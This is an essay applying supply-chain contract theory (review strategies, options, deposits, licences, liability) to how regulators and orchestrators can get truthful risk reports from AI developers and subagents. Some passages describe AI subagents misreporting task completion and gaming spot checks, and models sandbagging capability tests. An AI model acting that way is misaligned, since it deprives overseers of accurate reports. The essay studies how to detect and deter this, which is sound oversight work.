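If trust depends on the people involved, a supplier may prefer a rule that also works on an unscrupulous buyer. Demand is random, so a supplier who stopped believing the buyer after one forecast that turned out too high would soon punish an honest buyer too. A *review strategy* instead judges the buyer on many forecasts together. *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) works out such a strategy for a supplier and a buyer who deal with each other indefinitely under a simple price contract.

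In each period, demand conditions are either strong or weak, and only the buyer knows which. The buyer reports "high" or "low", the supplier builds capacity, and the buyer then places its order. The supplier sees the order but never the true demand. However, it knows how often conditions are strong in the long run and what orders to expect in each case, so it can run two tests.

One test counts how often the buyer has reported "high". If conditions are strong half the time, an honest buyer should report "high" in about half of all periods. The supplier allows a margin for chance, which with the usual 95% standard is 1.96 × √(0.25/*t*) after *t* periods. After 10 periods, the buyer can report "high" 8 times and pass. After 100 periods the limit is 59, and after 1,000 it is 530, or 53%. (This is the standard form of the test. Ren and colleagues divide by the number of "high" reports instead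 of the number of all reports, which makes the margin wider.)

A buyer could pass this test by reporting "high" the right number of times but in the wrong periods. The other test is therefore based on average orders. Suppose average demand is 350 in strong periods and 150 in weak ones, with a standard deviation of 60. After 25 "high" reports, an honest buyer's average order should be above 326. If five of those reports were false, the average would be about 310, and the buyer would probably fail. Average orders after "low" reports have a matching upper limit. A buyer could hide a false report by ordering more than it can sell, but it would have to pay for the surplus.

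The supplier keeps a running score of the buyer's reports. A "high" report earns a point if the buyer passes both tests in that period, and a "low" report earns a point if average orders after such reports are low enough. An honest buyer that passes each test 95% of the time and faces strong conditions half the time should earn a point in 92.6% of periods. The pass mark is somewhat lower, to allow for bad luck.

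During a review, the supplier believes the buyer's forecasts. The supplier ends the review early if the buyer no longer has a reason to be honest, for example because it has already earned enough points to pass. If the buyer passes, a new review begins. If it fails, the supplier ignores its forecasts for a punishment phase that lasts a fixed multiple of the maximum review length, then gives it another chance.

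A long review lets a supplier be strict with liars while rarely punishing honest buyers. Suppose a review lasts 100 periods and the pass mark is 10 points below the expected score. An honest buyer then has at most a 6.8% chance of failing, by the method in Ren and colleagues' proof. In a review of 1,000 periods, the supplier could set the pass mark 56 points below the expected score, a smaller share of the total, and the chance of failing would still drop to at most 2.2%. These figures are probably too optimistic because the proof treats the points as independent. Each test uses a running average, so a few unlucky early periods can make an honest buyer lose many points in a row.

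The manufacturer must also care enough about the future. In the forecast game, a large exaggeration earns a trusted manufacturer 400, while being trusted is worth about 2,009 per round on average. If a lie raises the chance of failing a review by only one percentage point, the punishment must be as bad as losing about 20 rounds of trust to deter it. If the manufacturer values each round 1% less than the one before, the punishment must last about 23 rounds. If it values each round 5% less, all future rounds together are worth only as much as 19 rounds today, so even permanent distrust would not deter the lie. A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience, which is why Ren and colleagues expect less honesty in industries where firms come and go quickly.

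Their theorem shows that with enough patience, long enough reviews and accurate enough tests, the buyer reports truthfully and earns almost as much as it would under full cooperation, and the supplier almost never has to punish it. But the theorem assumes that demand has only two levels, that it is drawn independently in each period, and that the supplier knows the probabilities.

### What happened in the semiconductor industry

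Real firms punish each other much more often. Before they published the theory, the same four researchers studied the forecasts of a large chip manufacturer. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 observations of the company's orders for production equipment from 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average, and some cost as much as $10 million.

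The company sent its suppliers "soft orders", forecasts that it could change or cancel, two years or more in advance. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted delivery. Suppliers needed longer than that to build the machine, so to deliver on time they had to start work based on the forecast. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm.

Suppliers delivered later if the company had recently cancelled more soft orders or changed more delivery dates. Cancellations caused longer delays when the industry was busy and suppliers had other customers for their capacity. The company also cancelled more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as tit for tat, in which each side responds to the other's bad behaviour with its own.

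Some of it may have had a more innocent explanation. A supplier with too many orders is late with all of them, though the analysis makes some allowance for this. The company may have cancelled late machines because it no longer needed them. The period also covers the end of the technology boom, when many honest forecasts turned out wrong. A supplier could not tell an inflated forecast from a real change of plan, so some of the punishment probably fell on honest revisions. This is the kind of mistake that long reviews are meant to prevent, but the measure of past cancellations covered only three months. (The results were similar with six or nine.)

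The company later began giving suppliers ranges instead of single figures, partly in response to these problems. A forecast of five to ten machines is still accurate when the plan changes from eight to six, so a supplier has less reason to see the change as a broken promise.

Trust also seems to help less with complex products. In data on the German car industry, Calzolari, Felli and colleagues (2019) found that suppliers invested more and delivered better parts in relationships with more trust, but only when the parts were technologically simple. The data do not show that trust caused the improvement, or that it would fail for other complex products. Still, they are a reason for caution about relying on trust in AI, where the products are complex.

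### A developer with few reports

A regulator could apply a review strategy to an AI developer. It would accept the developer's risk reports as long as they passed its tests, and otherwise treat every new model as if it had received no report. Ren and colleagues did not propose this use. It requires several assumptions, the most demanding of which is that the regulator knows how often an honest developer would report low danger.

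Suppose that half of all new models really are of low danger, and that a developer exaggerates by reporting "low" more often. The regulator wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer and a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one. If *p* is the honest share of "low" reports and *q* the exaggerated share, the approximate number of reports it needs is

*n* = [1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.282√(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*q* − *p*)²

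The table compares a developer that makes four major reports a year with a group of subagents that together make 1,000 reports a day. For the subagents, "low danger" becomes "task completed", and an honest share of 50% means they really complete half of their tasks.

| Share of favourable reports (honest share 50%) | Reports needed | Time for the developer | Time for the subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
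| 51% | 21,400 | 5,350 years | 3 weeks |
| 55% | 850 | 213 years | 20 hours |
| 60% | 210 | 53 years | 5 hours |
| 70% | 50 | 12 years | 1 hour |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 years | 15 minutes |

The regulator could therefore catch only a developer that lied about most of its dangerous models. Even that assumes the models are independent cases. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks makes more reports, but a version that differs little from the last adds little evidence. The true share of dangerous models will also change as AI becomes more capable. A regulator could compare developers with one another instead of with a fixed share, but it would detect nothing if they all exaggerated equally.

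A regulator could adapt the test on average orders by comparing risk reports with the harm that follows. This would take even longer, because serious accidents are rare. If a developer reports a 1% risk per model per year and the true figure is 2%, the regulator would need about 1,200 model-years of data to detect the difference with the same error rates.

Tracking more frequent events would help. If there were 100 near misses for every serious accident, the regulator would have to distinguish one near miss per model per year from two, which takes about 12 model-years. But a developer that understates risk might not report its near misses either.

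Old records could also be useful. *Sales Information Transparency and Trust in Repeated Vertical Relationships* models a retailer that can share past sales figures with a manufacturer. The figures do not help the manufacturer predict future demand, but they let it work out what past demand was. Similarly, a regulator might ask for the full internal test results for models a developer has withdrawn. These results might reveal little about the next model, but they would show whether the developer's earlier reports were honest.

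The threat of losing trust may still not deter a lie about an exceptionally valuable model. Suppose one round of the forecast game has stakes 100 times larger than usual, so that an exaggeration earns 40,000 instead of 400. A manufacturer that values each round 5% less than the one before would lose at most 19 × 2,009, or about 38,000, if the supplier never trusted it again, so it would gain by lying even if it were certain to be caught. A developer that expects one model to decide who leads the industry could be in the same position, and a long record of honesty about less important models would not show whether it would be honest about that one.

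The regulator must also be willing to carry out the punishment. If it ignores a developer's reports, it loses whatever true information they contained, and it may have to run expensive tests of its own. A supplier with many customers can stop trusting one of them more easily than a regulator can stop trusting one of a few leading AI companies.

The experiments give some reason to expect a company's risk reports to be partly honest even without an effective threat, since people write those too. But the regulator's situation most resembles the treatment with expensive capacity and large noise, where reports were least informative. A wrong decision can do great harm, and the regulator can learn little from a good or bad outcome about whether the report was honest. The players also decided alone, while many people may work on a risk report, and it is unclear whether a group feels the same discomfort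 about lying as one person does.

### A subagent with thousands of reports

An orchestrator has less trouble getting enough reports. It can also check many of them directly against an execution log, which is much more efficient than counting how often a subagent claims success. If a subagent misreports results to raise its share of favourable reports from 50% to 55%, at least 5% of all its reports are false. The orchestrator would need about 850 reports to notice this from the count alone, but 45 random checks would give it a 90% chance of finding at least one false report.

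One false report does not prove a habit of exaggeration, because an honest agent can make mistakes. If 2% of an honest agent's reports are wrong, the orchestrator would need to check about 130 reports to tell that rate from 7%, which is a small number for a system that handles thousands of tasks. The orchestrator must choose these reports at random, and the subagent must not be able to tell which ones will be checked, or it could be accurate only in those.

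If many subagents run on the same AI model with similar instructions, the orchestrator can combine their records, because copies of a model are likely to share the same habits. A supplier, by contrast, cannot learn much about one buyer from another's forecasts. But the copies are also likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, so 1,000 of their reports may contain less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. The old record may also no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

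A track record can help an orchestrator decide which subagents to trust even if it does not make any of them more honest. The prospect of losing trust deters misreporting only if the reporter has a stake in future rounds. A subagent that stops running when its task is done and remembers nothing afterwards may lose nothing if the orchestrator distrusts the next copy. The prospect could still have an indirect effect if engineers use the record in training or if the company that sells the model fears losing customers. If neither applies, the orchestrator can still redo the work or give the task to a different model.

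The track record should also come from similar tasks. A subagent that reports accurately on simple file searches may still exaggerate about difficult programming, where it fails more often and has more failures to hide. An orchestrator could keep a separate score for each type of task, but each score would then rest on fewer reports. If 1,000 reports are spread evenly over 20 types of task, there are 50 for each. That is enough to detect a rise in claimed success from 50% to 70% from the count alone, but not a rise to 55%.

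## Contracts that make a false report expensive

A track record takes many reports to build, and an AI developer may make only a few important ones each year. A *commitment contract* can work the first time two parties deal. It ties the report to a payment, purchase or obligation that leaves the reporter worse off if the report is false, so the receiver can judge a claim by what the reporter is willing to sign.

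### Buying options on capacity

In Lariviere and Cachon's capacity game, the manufacturer offers the supplier a contract along with its forecast. Cachon (2003), in *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, analyzes a version where the manufacturer buys *options*, paying a fee now for each unit it might want and a further price for each unit it later takes. The supplier must build one unit of capacity for every option it sells. Without this requirement, called *forced compliance*, the supplier could keep the fees and build less.

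Suppose a product earns 10 per unit before the cost of capacity, and each unit of capacity costs 2. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 in a weak market and from 0 to 120 in a strong one, and only the manufacturer knows which market it faces. If *D* is the highest possible demand and *K* the capacity, expected sales are *K* − *K*²/2*D*, and the two firms' expected joint profit is

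10(*K* − *K*²/2*D*) − 2*K* = 8*K* − 5*K*²/*D*

This is highest when *K* is 0.8*D*, or 80 units in a weak market and 96 in a strong one. The joint profits are then 320 and 384.

The option prices can divide this profit in any proportion. To keep a share *λ*, the manufacturer pays 2*λ* for each option and the production cost plus 10(1 − *λ*) for each unit it takes. Its expected profit is then *λ* times the joint profit at any capacity. Unlike the manufacturer in the forecast game, it pays for part of any idle capacity, so for a given share it wants the capacity that maximizes the joint profit.

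But the manufacturer still has a reason to lie about the size of the shared profit. Suppose the supplier could earn 100 elsewhere and rejects any contract worth less. If it knew the market was strong, it would accept 100 out of a profit of 384, and the manufacturer would keep 74.0%. In a weak market it would want 100 out of 320, and the manufacturer would keep only 220, or 68.75%.

A manufacturer in a weak market might therefore offer the contract meant for a strong one. It would have to buy 96 options, which would reduce the joint profit from 320 to 307.2. But its 74.0% share would be 227.2, which is 7.2 more than it would earn by telling the truth, and the supplier would get only 80.

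To be believed, a manufacturer in a strong market has to ask for a smaller share. The largest share that would not tempt a manufacturer in a weak market is

220 / 307.2 = 71.6%

This leaves the manufacturer in the strong market with 275 instead of 284. The 9 it gives up to be believed goes to the supplier. The contract meant for a weak market would earn the manufacturer only about 257. The supplier builds the best capacity in both cases, so the firms lose no joint profit.

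The cost of being believed depends on how much the two markets differ. If the maximum demand in the strong market were only 105, the manufacturer would give up about 4. The cost peaks at just over 9 when that maximum is about 117. It disappears above 131, because a manufacturer in a weak market would then have to buy far too many options to pass as one in a strong market.

Sometimes a manufacturer in a strong market does better not to prove that the market is strong. It can offer the same contract as a manufacturer in a weak market would, so the supplier learns nothing from the offer and judges either one by the average market. Cachon compares this to a very healthy person who accepts a standard group life insurance plan to avoid a medical examination. In the manufacturer example, both types earn more from a shared contract if the supplier already puts the chance of a strong market above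 59%. A safe AI developer that its regulator already trusts might likewise see no reason to give anything up to prove that it is safe.

Firms can also write an options contract as an ordinary order with a cancellation fee. The manufacturer in the strong market would order 96 units at 4.27 above the production cost and pay 1.43 for each unit it cancelled. Cisco's customers might have placed fewer duplicate orders in 2000 if each cancellation had carried a fee.

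Options do not remove every reason to lie. Cachon describes a model by Brown in which the manufacturer reports both its expected demand and how uncertain that demand is. Uncertainty lowers the joint profit, so a manufacturer that claims to be certain can persuade the supplier to accept a smaller share. Brown's solution makes part of the order firm and leaves only the rest open to cancellation.

### A menu from the supplier

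In the options contract, the manufacturer moves first and pays to be believed. The supplier can instead move first and offer a menu. *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) develops such a contract, called *capacity reservation*, in which the manufacturer pays a fixed fee to reserve a certain capacity, plus a price for each unit it buys.

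*Capacity Reservation and Wholesale Price Contracts under Forecast Sharing* (Schiffels and Voigt, 2021) calculates the best menu for a simple case with the same prices and capacity cost as the forecast game. Demand is equally likely to be weak (between 0 and 200) or strong (between 200 and 400).

| Capacity reserved | Reservation fee | Manufacturer's profit if demand is weak | Manufacturer's profit if demand is strong |
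|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,344 | 0 | 256 |
| 280 | 6,344 | −3,844 | 256 |

A manufacturer with weak demand would lose heavily on the larger reservation, so it chooses the smaller one. A manufacturer with strong demand earns the same from both, but would prefer the larger one if the supplier reduced its fee by 1.

The supplier has to leave the strong manufacturer a profit of 256, because the manufacturer could always pretend to be weak. This is also why the smaller reservation is only 64 units, even though 80 would maximise joint profit under weak demand. If it were 80 units, the strong manufacturer could earn 400 by pretending. Cutting the reservation to 64 costs the supplier 64 when demand is weak and saves it 144 when demand is strong.

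With a price-only contract and no believable forecast, the supplier would earn 600 on average and the manufacturer 1,800. The menu raises the supplier's profit to 5,440 and cuts the manufacturer's to 128. Their combined profit rises from 42.9% to 99.4% of the maximum possible, but almost all of it goes to the supplier. The calculation assumes that the manufacturer would earn nothing if it refused the menu. A manufacturer that could insist on the price-only contract would refuse the menu.

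The menu also reverses the manufacturer's incentive to overstate demand. If the supplier asks for a forecast before writing the menu, the manufacturer wants to understate demand, because a supplier that expects weak demand charges lower fees.

Schiffels and Voigt ran an experiment with 234 participants in Hamburg to see whether people can use such a contract. Some suppliers set only a capacity, while others had to design a menu. Most of these menus were poor. When the forecast was for low demand, the suppliers designing menus trusted it when they should have allowed for a lie. Fewer than 14% of their menus then included a capacity above 200, which a buyer with strong demand would need.

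The menus still exposed many of the liars. Buyers who had forecast low demand when it was high chose the largest reservation 87% of the time. Those who had forecast high demand when it was low never chose it, and 65% of the time they took the option with no fee. Suppliers earned more with menus than with a simple price, and buyers earned less. The suppliers gained more than the buyers lost when capacity was expensive, but the gains and losses cancelled out when it was cheap. Menus had no advantage over a simple price when the buyer was honest.

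### An order in advance

Özer and Wei's other contract is an *advance purchase*, in which the manufacturer places a firm order before the supplier builds. The manufacturer signals its forecast through this order and bears the cost if the order is too large.

In the earlier forecast game, the private forecast was either −100 or +100, and a manufacturer with weak demand gained 400 by claiming that demand was strong. The supplier could deter this lie by believing the claim only if the manufacturer first orders 149 units, which it must pay for even if it cannot sell them. Weak demand is between 125 and 175 units, so a lying manufacturer would have almost 6 units left over on average. At 75 each, they would cost it 432, more than it gains from the lie. A manufacturer with strong demand always sells at least 325 units, so the order costs it nothing.

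A non-refundable fee of just over 400 would also deter the lie, but the honest manufacturer would have to pay it too. As Cachon explains, a firm order costs the manufacturer something only if demand falls short. The firm order's advantage is much smaller when the two demand ranges overlap. If demand runs from 0 to 100 in a weak market and from 0 to 120 in a strong one, an order for 60 units would leave an average of 18 unsold in the weak market and 15 in the strong one. The honest manufacturer would then pay almost as much as the liar, and the unsold units would be wasted.

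Even a supplier that knows the true forecast builds too little. In the forecast game, the supplier earns 15 on each unit it sells, while the two firms together earn 40. It therefore builds 335 units for a manufacturer with strong demand, when 345 would be best for the two firms together. Özer and Wei show that an advance purchase combined with a suitable *payback* agreement, in which the manufacturer compensates the supplier for idle capacity, can restore full efficiency.

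The right payment in the forecast game is 37.50 per idle unit. At a capacity of 345, the last unit has a 60% chance of selling for 75 and a 40% chance of earning the supplier 37.50 for standing idle, so it brings in 60 on average, which equals its cost. The manufacturer now gets 62.5% of the joint profit at any capacity, so it wants 345 units too. It earns 8,375 and the supplier earns 5,025, slightly more than the 8,350 and 4,950 they would earn if the supplier knew the forecast but received no payback. In this simple case, payback alone would make the forecast credible, provided the manufacturer can check how much capacity stood idle.

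### A deposit that only a safe developer would risk

A manufacturer wants to look strong, but an AI developer dealing with a regulator usually wants to look safe. A commitment contract must therefore cost a developer more when its model is dangerous. The supply-chain papers do not cover this case, but their reasoning extends to it.

Suppose light oversight is worth 50 to a developer. A specified harm has a 1% chance if the developer's model is safe and a 10% chance if it is risky. Only the developer knows whether the model is safe. The regulator offers light oversight to any developer that puts down a deposit, which the developer forfeits if the harm occurs.

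A safe developer expects to lose 1% of the deposit, so it accepts any deposit below 5,000. A risky developer expects to lose 10%, so it refuses any deposit above 500. Any deposit between 500 and 5,000 therefore separates the two. The arrangement is called signalling when developers offer the deposit themselves, and screening when the regulator sets the terms and lets them choose.

The safe developer bears the cost of this arrangement, since it will sometimes lose the deposit despite having told the truth. With a deposit just above 500, the developer's expected loss is about 5. A larger deposit, such as 1,600, raises that loss to 16, but the regulator could then misjudge the value of light oversight by a factor of three in either direction and still separate the two types.

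This assumes that light oversight is worth the same to both developers. In general, the deposit must be larger than

value to the risky developer ÷ its chance of harm

and smaller than

value to the safe developer ÷ its chance of harm

If light oversight is worth 50 to the safe developer and 600 to the risky one, the deposit would have to be above 6,000 and below 5,000, which is impossible. This could easily happen in practice, because close inspection might only delay a safe model but stop the release of a risky one, so the risky developer would have far more to gain from avoiding it.

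Developers also lose money by leaving the deposit with the regulator. If each loses 5% a year and the deposit lasts one year, the total cost is about 6% of the deposit for the safe developer and 15% for the risky one. The deposit must then be between about 333 and 833. A harm that takes several years to appear would require a longer deposit, which would increase this loss. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce it.

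A single deposit sorts developers into only two groups, but a menu of deposits can sort them into more. Suppose moderate oversight is worth 30 to each developer and requires a deposit of 500, while light oversight is worth 50 and requires 1,500. Developers with less than a 2% chance of harm would choose light oversight, those between 2% and 6% would choose moderate oversight, and the rest would pay no deposit and accept full oversight.

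The deposit may also lead a risky developer to make its model safer. If the deposit is 1,000 and the developer reduces its chance of harm from 10% to 1%, it would gain 50 from light oversight and expect to lose 10 of the deposit. It would therefore spend up to 40 on the improvement.

If the regulator does not know the probabilities, it could set the deposit by auction. Suppose three developers with a 1%, 2% and 10% chance of harm compete for one place under light oversight, which is worth 50 to each of them. The largest deposits they would risk are then 5,000, 2,500 and 500. If the highest bidder wins but deposits only the second-highest bid, each does best to bid its true limit. The safest developer wins, deposits 2,500 and expects to lose 25. The regulator could not identify the safest developer from cash bids, because light oversight is worth the same to all three. But a risky developer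 could still win the deposit auction if it valued light oversight highly enough.

In an *all-pay auction*, every bidder pays whether or not it wins. Developers could compete by spending on safety, with the regulator rewarding those whose models did best in its tests. A developer would lose what it had spent if its rivals scored higher. This could make models safer, but the regulator would rely on its own tests, and the developers' spending would not show that those tests were accurate.

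### Proposals for AI regulation

Several published proposals would have AI companies risk money on their safety claims, though they differ in what a company can lose. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) that regulators must account for companies that know more than they do and behave strategically. A summary on the website aritang describes his solution as a menu with two tracks. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes licences whose value depends on test results. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) studies insurance for companies that operate AI agents. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should pay for the harm they cause.

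| Proposal | What the company stakes | What triggers the loss | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fryer, open track | Penalties for hiding a danger | An auditor's findings | Economic argument |
| Fryer, closed track | Compensation equal to the full social cost | Actual harm | Economic argument |
| *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* | An entry fee | Poor test results | Proofs, a test on bird images and simulations |
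| *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* | Charges for an agent's actions, and penalties | The actions themselves, and which model the operator reports | Proofs |
| Weil | Compensation for victims | Actual harm, even if the developer was careful | Legal argument |

On Fryer's open track, a company gets lighter rules if it gives a certified auditor full access. On the closed track, it can keep its secrets but must pay for any harm. According to the summary, a risky company would probably choose the closed track because the audit would ruin it.

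Whether that happens depends on how good the audit is. Suppose the harm would cost 1,000, so the closed track has an expected cost of 10 for a safe company and 100 for a risky one. Suppose also that the open track saves 20 in compliance costs but carries a penalty of 300 for failing the audit, and that the auditor fails half of risky companies and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. The open track then costs the risky company 130 on average and gives the safe company an average net gain of 5, so each chooses the track meant for it. With a penalty of 150, the risky company's expected cost on the open track falls to 55, and it would choose that track too.

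The closed track already costs a risky company ten times as much as it costs a safe one, which pushes the risky company towards the audit. To offset this, the gap between their expected audit penalties must exceed the gap between their expected liabilities, which is 90 in this example. If the auditor could barely tell the two companies apart, the penalty would have to be enormous, and many safe companies might avoid the audit.

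Legal pressure can drive out safe products. Fryer reports that some client companies dropped hiring algorithms because the legal exposure was not worth it, even though the algorithms had chosen people more on merit than human judgment alone did. A deposit above 5,000 would similarly drive away even the safe developer. Fryer's example covers only companies that Fryer advises, so it does not show how common the problem is.

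A company may also not know how risky its own model is, and its choice from a menu of contracts can reveal only what it believes. If a developer wrongly thinks its model has a 1% chance of causing harm, it will readily risk a deposit of 1,000.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes licences that work without waiting for harm to occur. A company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value, up to a fixed limit, depends on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. On average, the licence should be worth no more than the fee to any company whose model breaks the rules, and more than the fee to every company that complies.

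Suppose the fee is 15, a licence can be worth at most 250, and the rule requires a model to be more than 90% accurate. The licence's value starts at 15. The developer can bet on each test question so that a correct answer raises that value by 5.6% and a wrong answer halves it. At 90% accuracy, the gains and losses balance on average, so the developer cannot expect to make a profit. At 95% accuracy, the licence's value would typically grow by about 1.7% per question and reach the limit after about 170 questions.

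The paper tested a similar licence with the same fee and limit on two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. One classifier often did this, and its licence never recovered the fee. The other's training made it rely less on the background, and its licence reached the limit. The difference came almost entirely from difficult pictures, such as water birds on land.

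The paper also proves that such a scheme can keep out every company that breaks the rules and attract every company that follows them if and only if the set of forbidden test results is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, and convexity means that any mixture of forbidden results is also forbidden. In a simulation, a company that switched at random between three forbidden models could get a licence when the regulator compared its results with each model separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited mixtures.

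This limits what a regulator can require. Suppose a rule forbids a model from favouring either of two groups of people. A company could alternate between a model that favours one group and a model that favours the other, and its overall results would look balanced. The paper's theorem implies that no licence based only on those overall results could enforce the rule perfectly.

Licences also work only as well as the tests behind them. They suit rules that require a skill, such as classifying birds correctly, but not rules that forbid one, such as the ability to build a weapon, because a model can pass by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). A developer that expected this could confidently bet that its model would pass, and the regulator would learn nothing about the danger from the size of the bet.

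Liability avoids the problem of unreliable tests because the developer pays only when harm occurs. The law already applies *strict liability* to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, so those responsible must pay for harm even if they were careful. Weil argues for treating the most advanced AI similarly. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, argues that people need not agree on the size of the risk beforehand, because what developers pay depends on the actual injuries.

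Strict liability can make a developer's reports less necessary, though it does not by itself make them truthful, since the developer owes the same amount whatever it said. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to use what it knows to prevent harm, so the regulator does not have to extract that knowledge first. This works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer has enough money to pay them.

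Insurance could provide the money, but the insurer would then face the problem of false reports. Suppose developers need a deposit of 1,000 to get light oversight and are too small to raise it without insurance. An insurer that can tell safe developers from risky ones might charge the safe ones 10 and the risky ones 100. Light oversight is worth only 50 to a developer, so the risky ones would not buy insurance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would have to charge everyone the same premium. If two in nine developers are risky, it would break even at 30. Both types would pay that, so the deposit would not distinguish them. If safe developers could put up their own money, only risky ones would buy insurance, and the premium would rise to 100.

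An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to investigate. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, the insurer must find out which AI model a company is using, because the company may report one model and run another. The insurer offers a menu of safe default actions for the different models, along with a schedule of penalties. The paper also proves that a common safety rule, which treats an invalid output from the agent as a safe outcome, can let the company operating the agent gain from the agent's failures.

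## Where commitment contracts fail, and what bank regulation shows

The earlier examples assumed that suppliers built all the capacity they had promised and that developers could cover their deposits. If either assumption fails, a party can sign the contract and still gain by breaking its word.

### Fees for capacity that nobody builds

In the options contract, a manufacturer in a strong market bought 96 options at 1.43 each. But the manufacturer may be unable to prove how much capacity the supplier built, because capacity depends on work practices, production schedules and the yield of components. Cachon therefore also considers *voluntary compliance*, in which the supplier collects the fee for all 96 options and then builds whatever capacity earns it the most.

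The fee is the same however much capacity the supplier builds, so it does not affect that decision. The supplier's return on capacity comes from the 2.84 above production cost that it earns on each unit the manufacturer takes. A unit of capacity costs 2, so it is worth building only if the chance of needing it is above 2/2.84, or about 70%. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 120, so that chance falls to about 70% at 35 units, and the supplier stops there.

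| What the supplier owes for each unit it fails to deliver | Capacity built | Supplier's profit | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 152 | 79 |
| A refund of the 1.43 fee | 64 | 127 | 213 |
| A penalty of 7.16 | 96 | 109 | 275 |

A refund is too small because the supplier pays it only when the manufacturer asks for more than the supplier can deliver. If demand is low, the supplier keeps the fees for options it could not have honoured, and the manufacturer does not find out. The penalty in the last row equals the manufacturer's lost profit on each missing unit, which is five times the fee. Cachon cites Erkoc and Wu, who found penalties that secure compliance in a similar contract.

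If the manufacturer cannot enforce any penalty, it can influence the supplier only through the price it pays for the units it finally buys. Suppose the supplier will accept any profit, however small. The manufacturer's best price is then 4 above production cost whether the market is strong or weak, and the supplier builds 60 units if it believes the market is strong and 50 if it believes the market is weak. A manufacturer in a weak market would gain 27 by convincing the supplier that the market is strong.

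A manufacturer in a strong market could pay a flat fee of 27 to be believed, which would leave it with 243 instead of 270. Raising the price to 5.16 above production cost leaves it slightly better off, with 247. The higher price also makes the supplier build more, and extra capacity is worth more in a strong market. But the supplier still builds only 73 units, when 96 would be best for the two firms together. Cachon concludes more generally that under voluntary compliance, firms can share information only by giving up some of their joint profit.

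Real contracts usually fall somewhere between forced and voluntary compliance. An AI safeguard that a developer seldom needs is a little like spare capacity. A developer might get lighter oversight by promising to keep a team on call that can shut down a misbehaving model, then save money by leaving the team half staffed. The regulator would discover this only in an emergency, unless it inspected the team beforehand. By analogy with the options contract, making the developer give back what it saved would not deter it.

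### Penalties that the reporter cannot pay

A risky developer with a 10% chance of causing harm would not put down a deposit of 500 to get light oversight worth 50. But suppose the regulator instead accepts a promise to pay 500 if the developer causes harm, and the developer has only 100 in assets. The developer then expects to lose 10 and gains 50, so it signs. This problem is called *limited liability*. A company cannot lose more than it has, so raising the penalty beyond its assets has no effect.

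Taking the money in advance solves the problem for the regulator, but it also shuts out every safe developer that cannot raise 500.

This problem is much worse for rare harms, because a harm that is one-tenth as likely requires a deposit ten times as large. If light oversight is worth $50 million to the developer, the regulator needs a deposit of $500 million when the chance of harm is 10%, $5 billion when it is 1% and $50 billion when it is 0.1%. A disaster might also bankrupt the developer anyway, in which case a further penalty would add no deterrent.

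Deposits are therefore better suited to fairly common harms, such as security breaches, provided that developers cannot hide them.

### Receivers that change the rules

The reporter also has to trust the receiver not to use the report against it later. A developer that declines the deposit reveals that it thinks its model is risky. Suppose the regulator uses this information a year later to impose rules that cost the developer another 30. Honesty then costs the developer 80 instead of 50, and the deposit must exceed 800 to deter a lie. If the later rules cost 450, the deposit would have to exceed 5,000, which even the safe developer would refuse.

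A law or contract could fix the terms for several years. The developer could also report to a body that cannot write rules. But a regulator should probably promise only that it won't punish a developer for revealing a serious danger, not that it will ignore the danger.

A regulator may also be too lenient. If a developer has millions of customers, the regulator may hesitate to take a deposit whose loss would put the developer out of business. A developer that sees a 60% chance of keeping its money even when it should lose it will treat a deposit of 1,000 as if it were 400, which is too small to separate risky developers from safe ones.

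If the scheme is voluntary, heavy penalties can drive away honest developers. Suppose membership is worth 20 to a developer after its costs, and hiding an incident would save it another 30. The regulator penalises half of the members that hide incidents and, by mistake, 5% of honest members. Members do better by being honest if the penalty is above 67 (30/0.45), and honest developers will join if it is below 400 (20/0.05). If the regulator catches only 10% of those that hide incidents, the penalty must be above 600, which would keep honest developers out. No penalty then works, so the regulator has to get better at telling honest members from dishonest ones.

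### Why most firms still use a simple price

These difficulties may help explain why the contracts in the supply-chain literature are less common in practice than in theory. Ren and colleagues report that contracts with a simple price per unit are still the most widely used, including in the aircraft and semiconductor equipment industries. Such contracts leave the supplier exposed if the buyer changes its plans. In November 2004, American Airlines postponed the purchase of 54 of the 56 Boeing aircraft it had planned to receive between 2006 and 2010, which was estimated to cost Boeing up to $2.7 billion.

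The usual explanation is that simple contracts are cheaper to run. Cachon points out that nobody had measured how much cheaper, and rejects the explanation that managers are simply irrational, because no evidence could refute it. A simple contract may also lose little. In the options example, if the supplier knew the market was strong, a price of 4 above production cost would give the two firms 330 of a possible 384, or 86%.

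Ren and colleagues suggest that long relationships achieve much of what a complex contract would. An AI regulator receives too few reports from each developer to rely on such relationships, so it cannot assume it can manage without commitment contracts just because Boeing does.

### A proposal to let banks set their own requirements

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold *capital*, shareholder funding that can absorb losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier trading, but they rely on banks to report how risky their trading is. Capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to understate the risk, as an AI developer might in its risk report.

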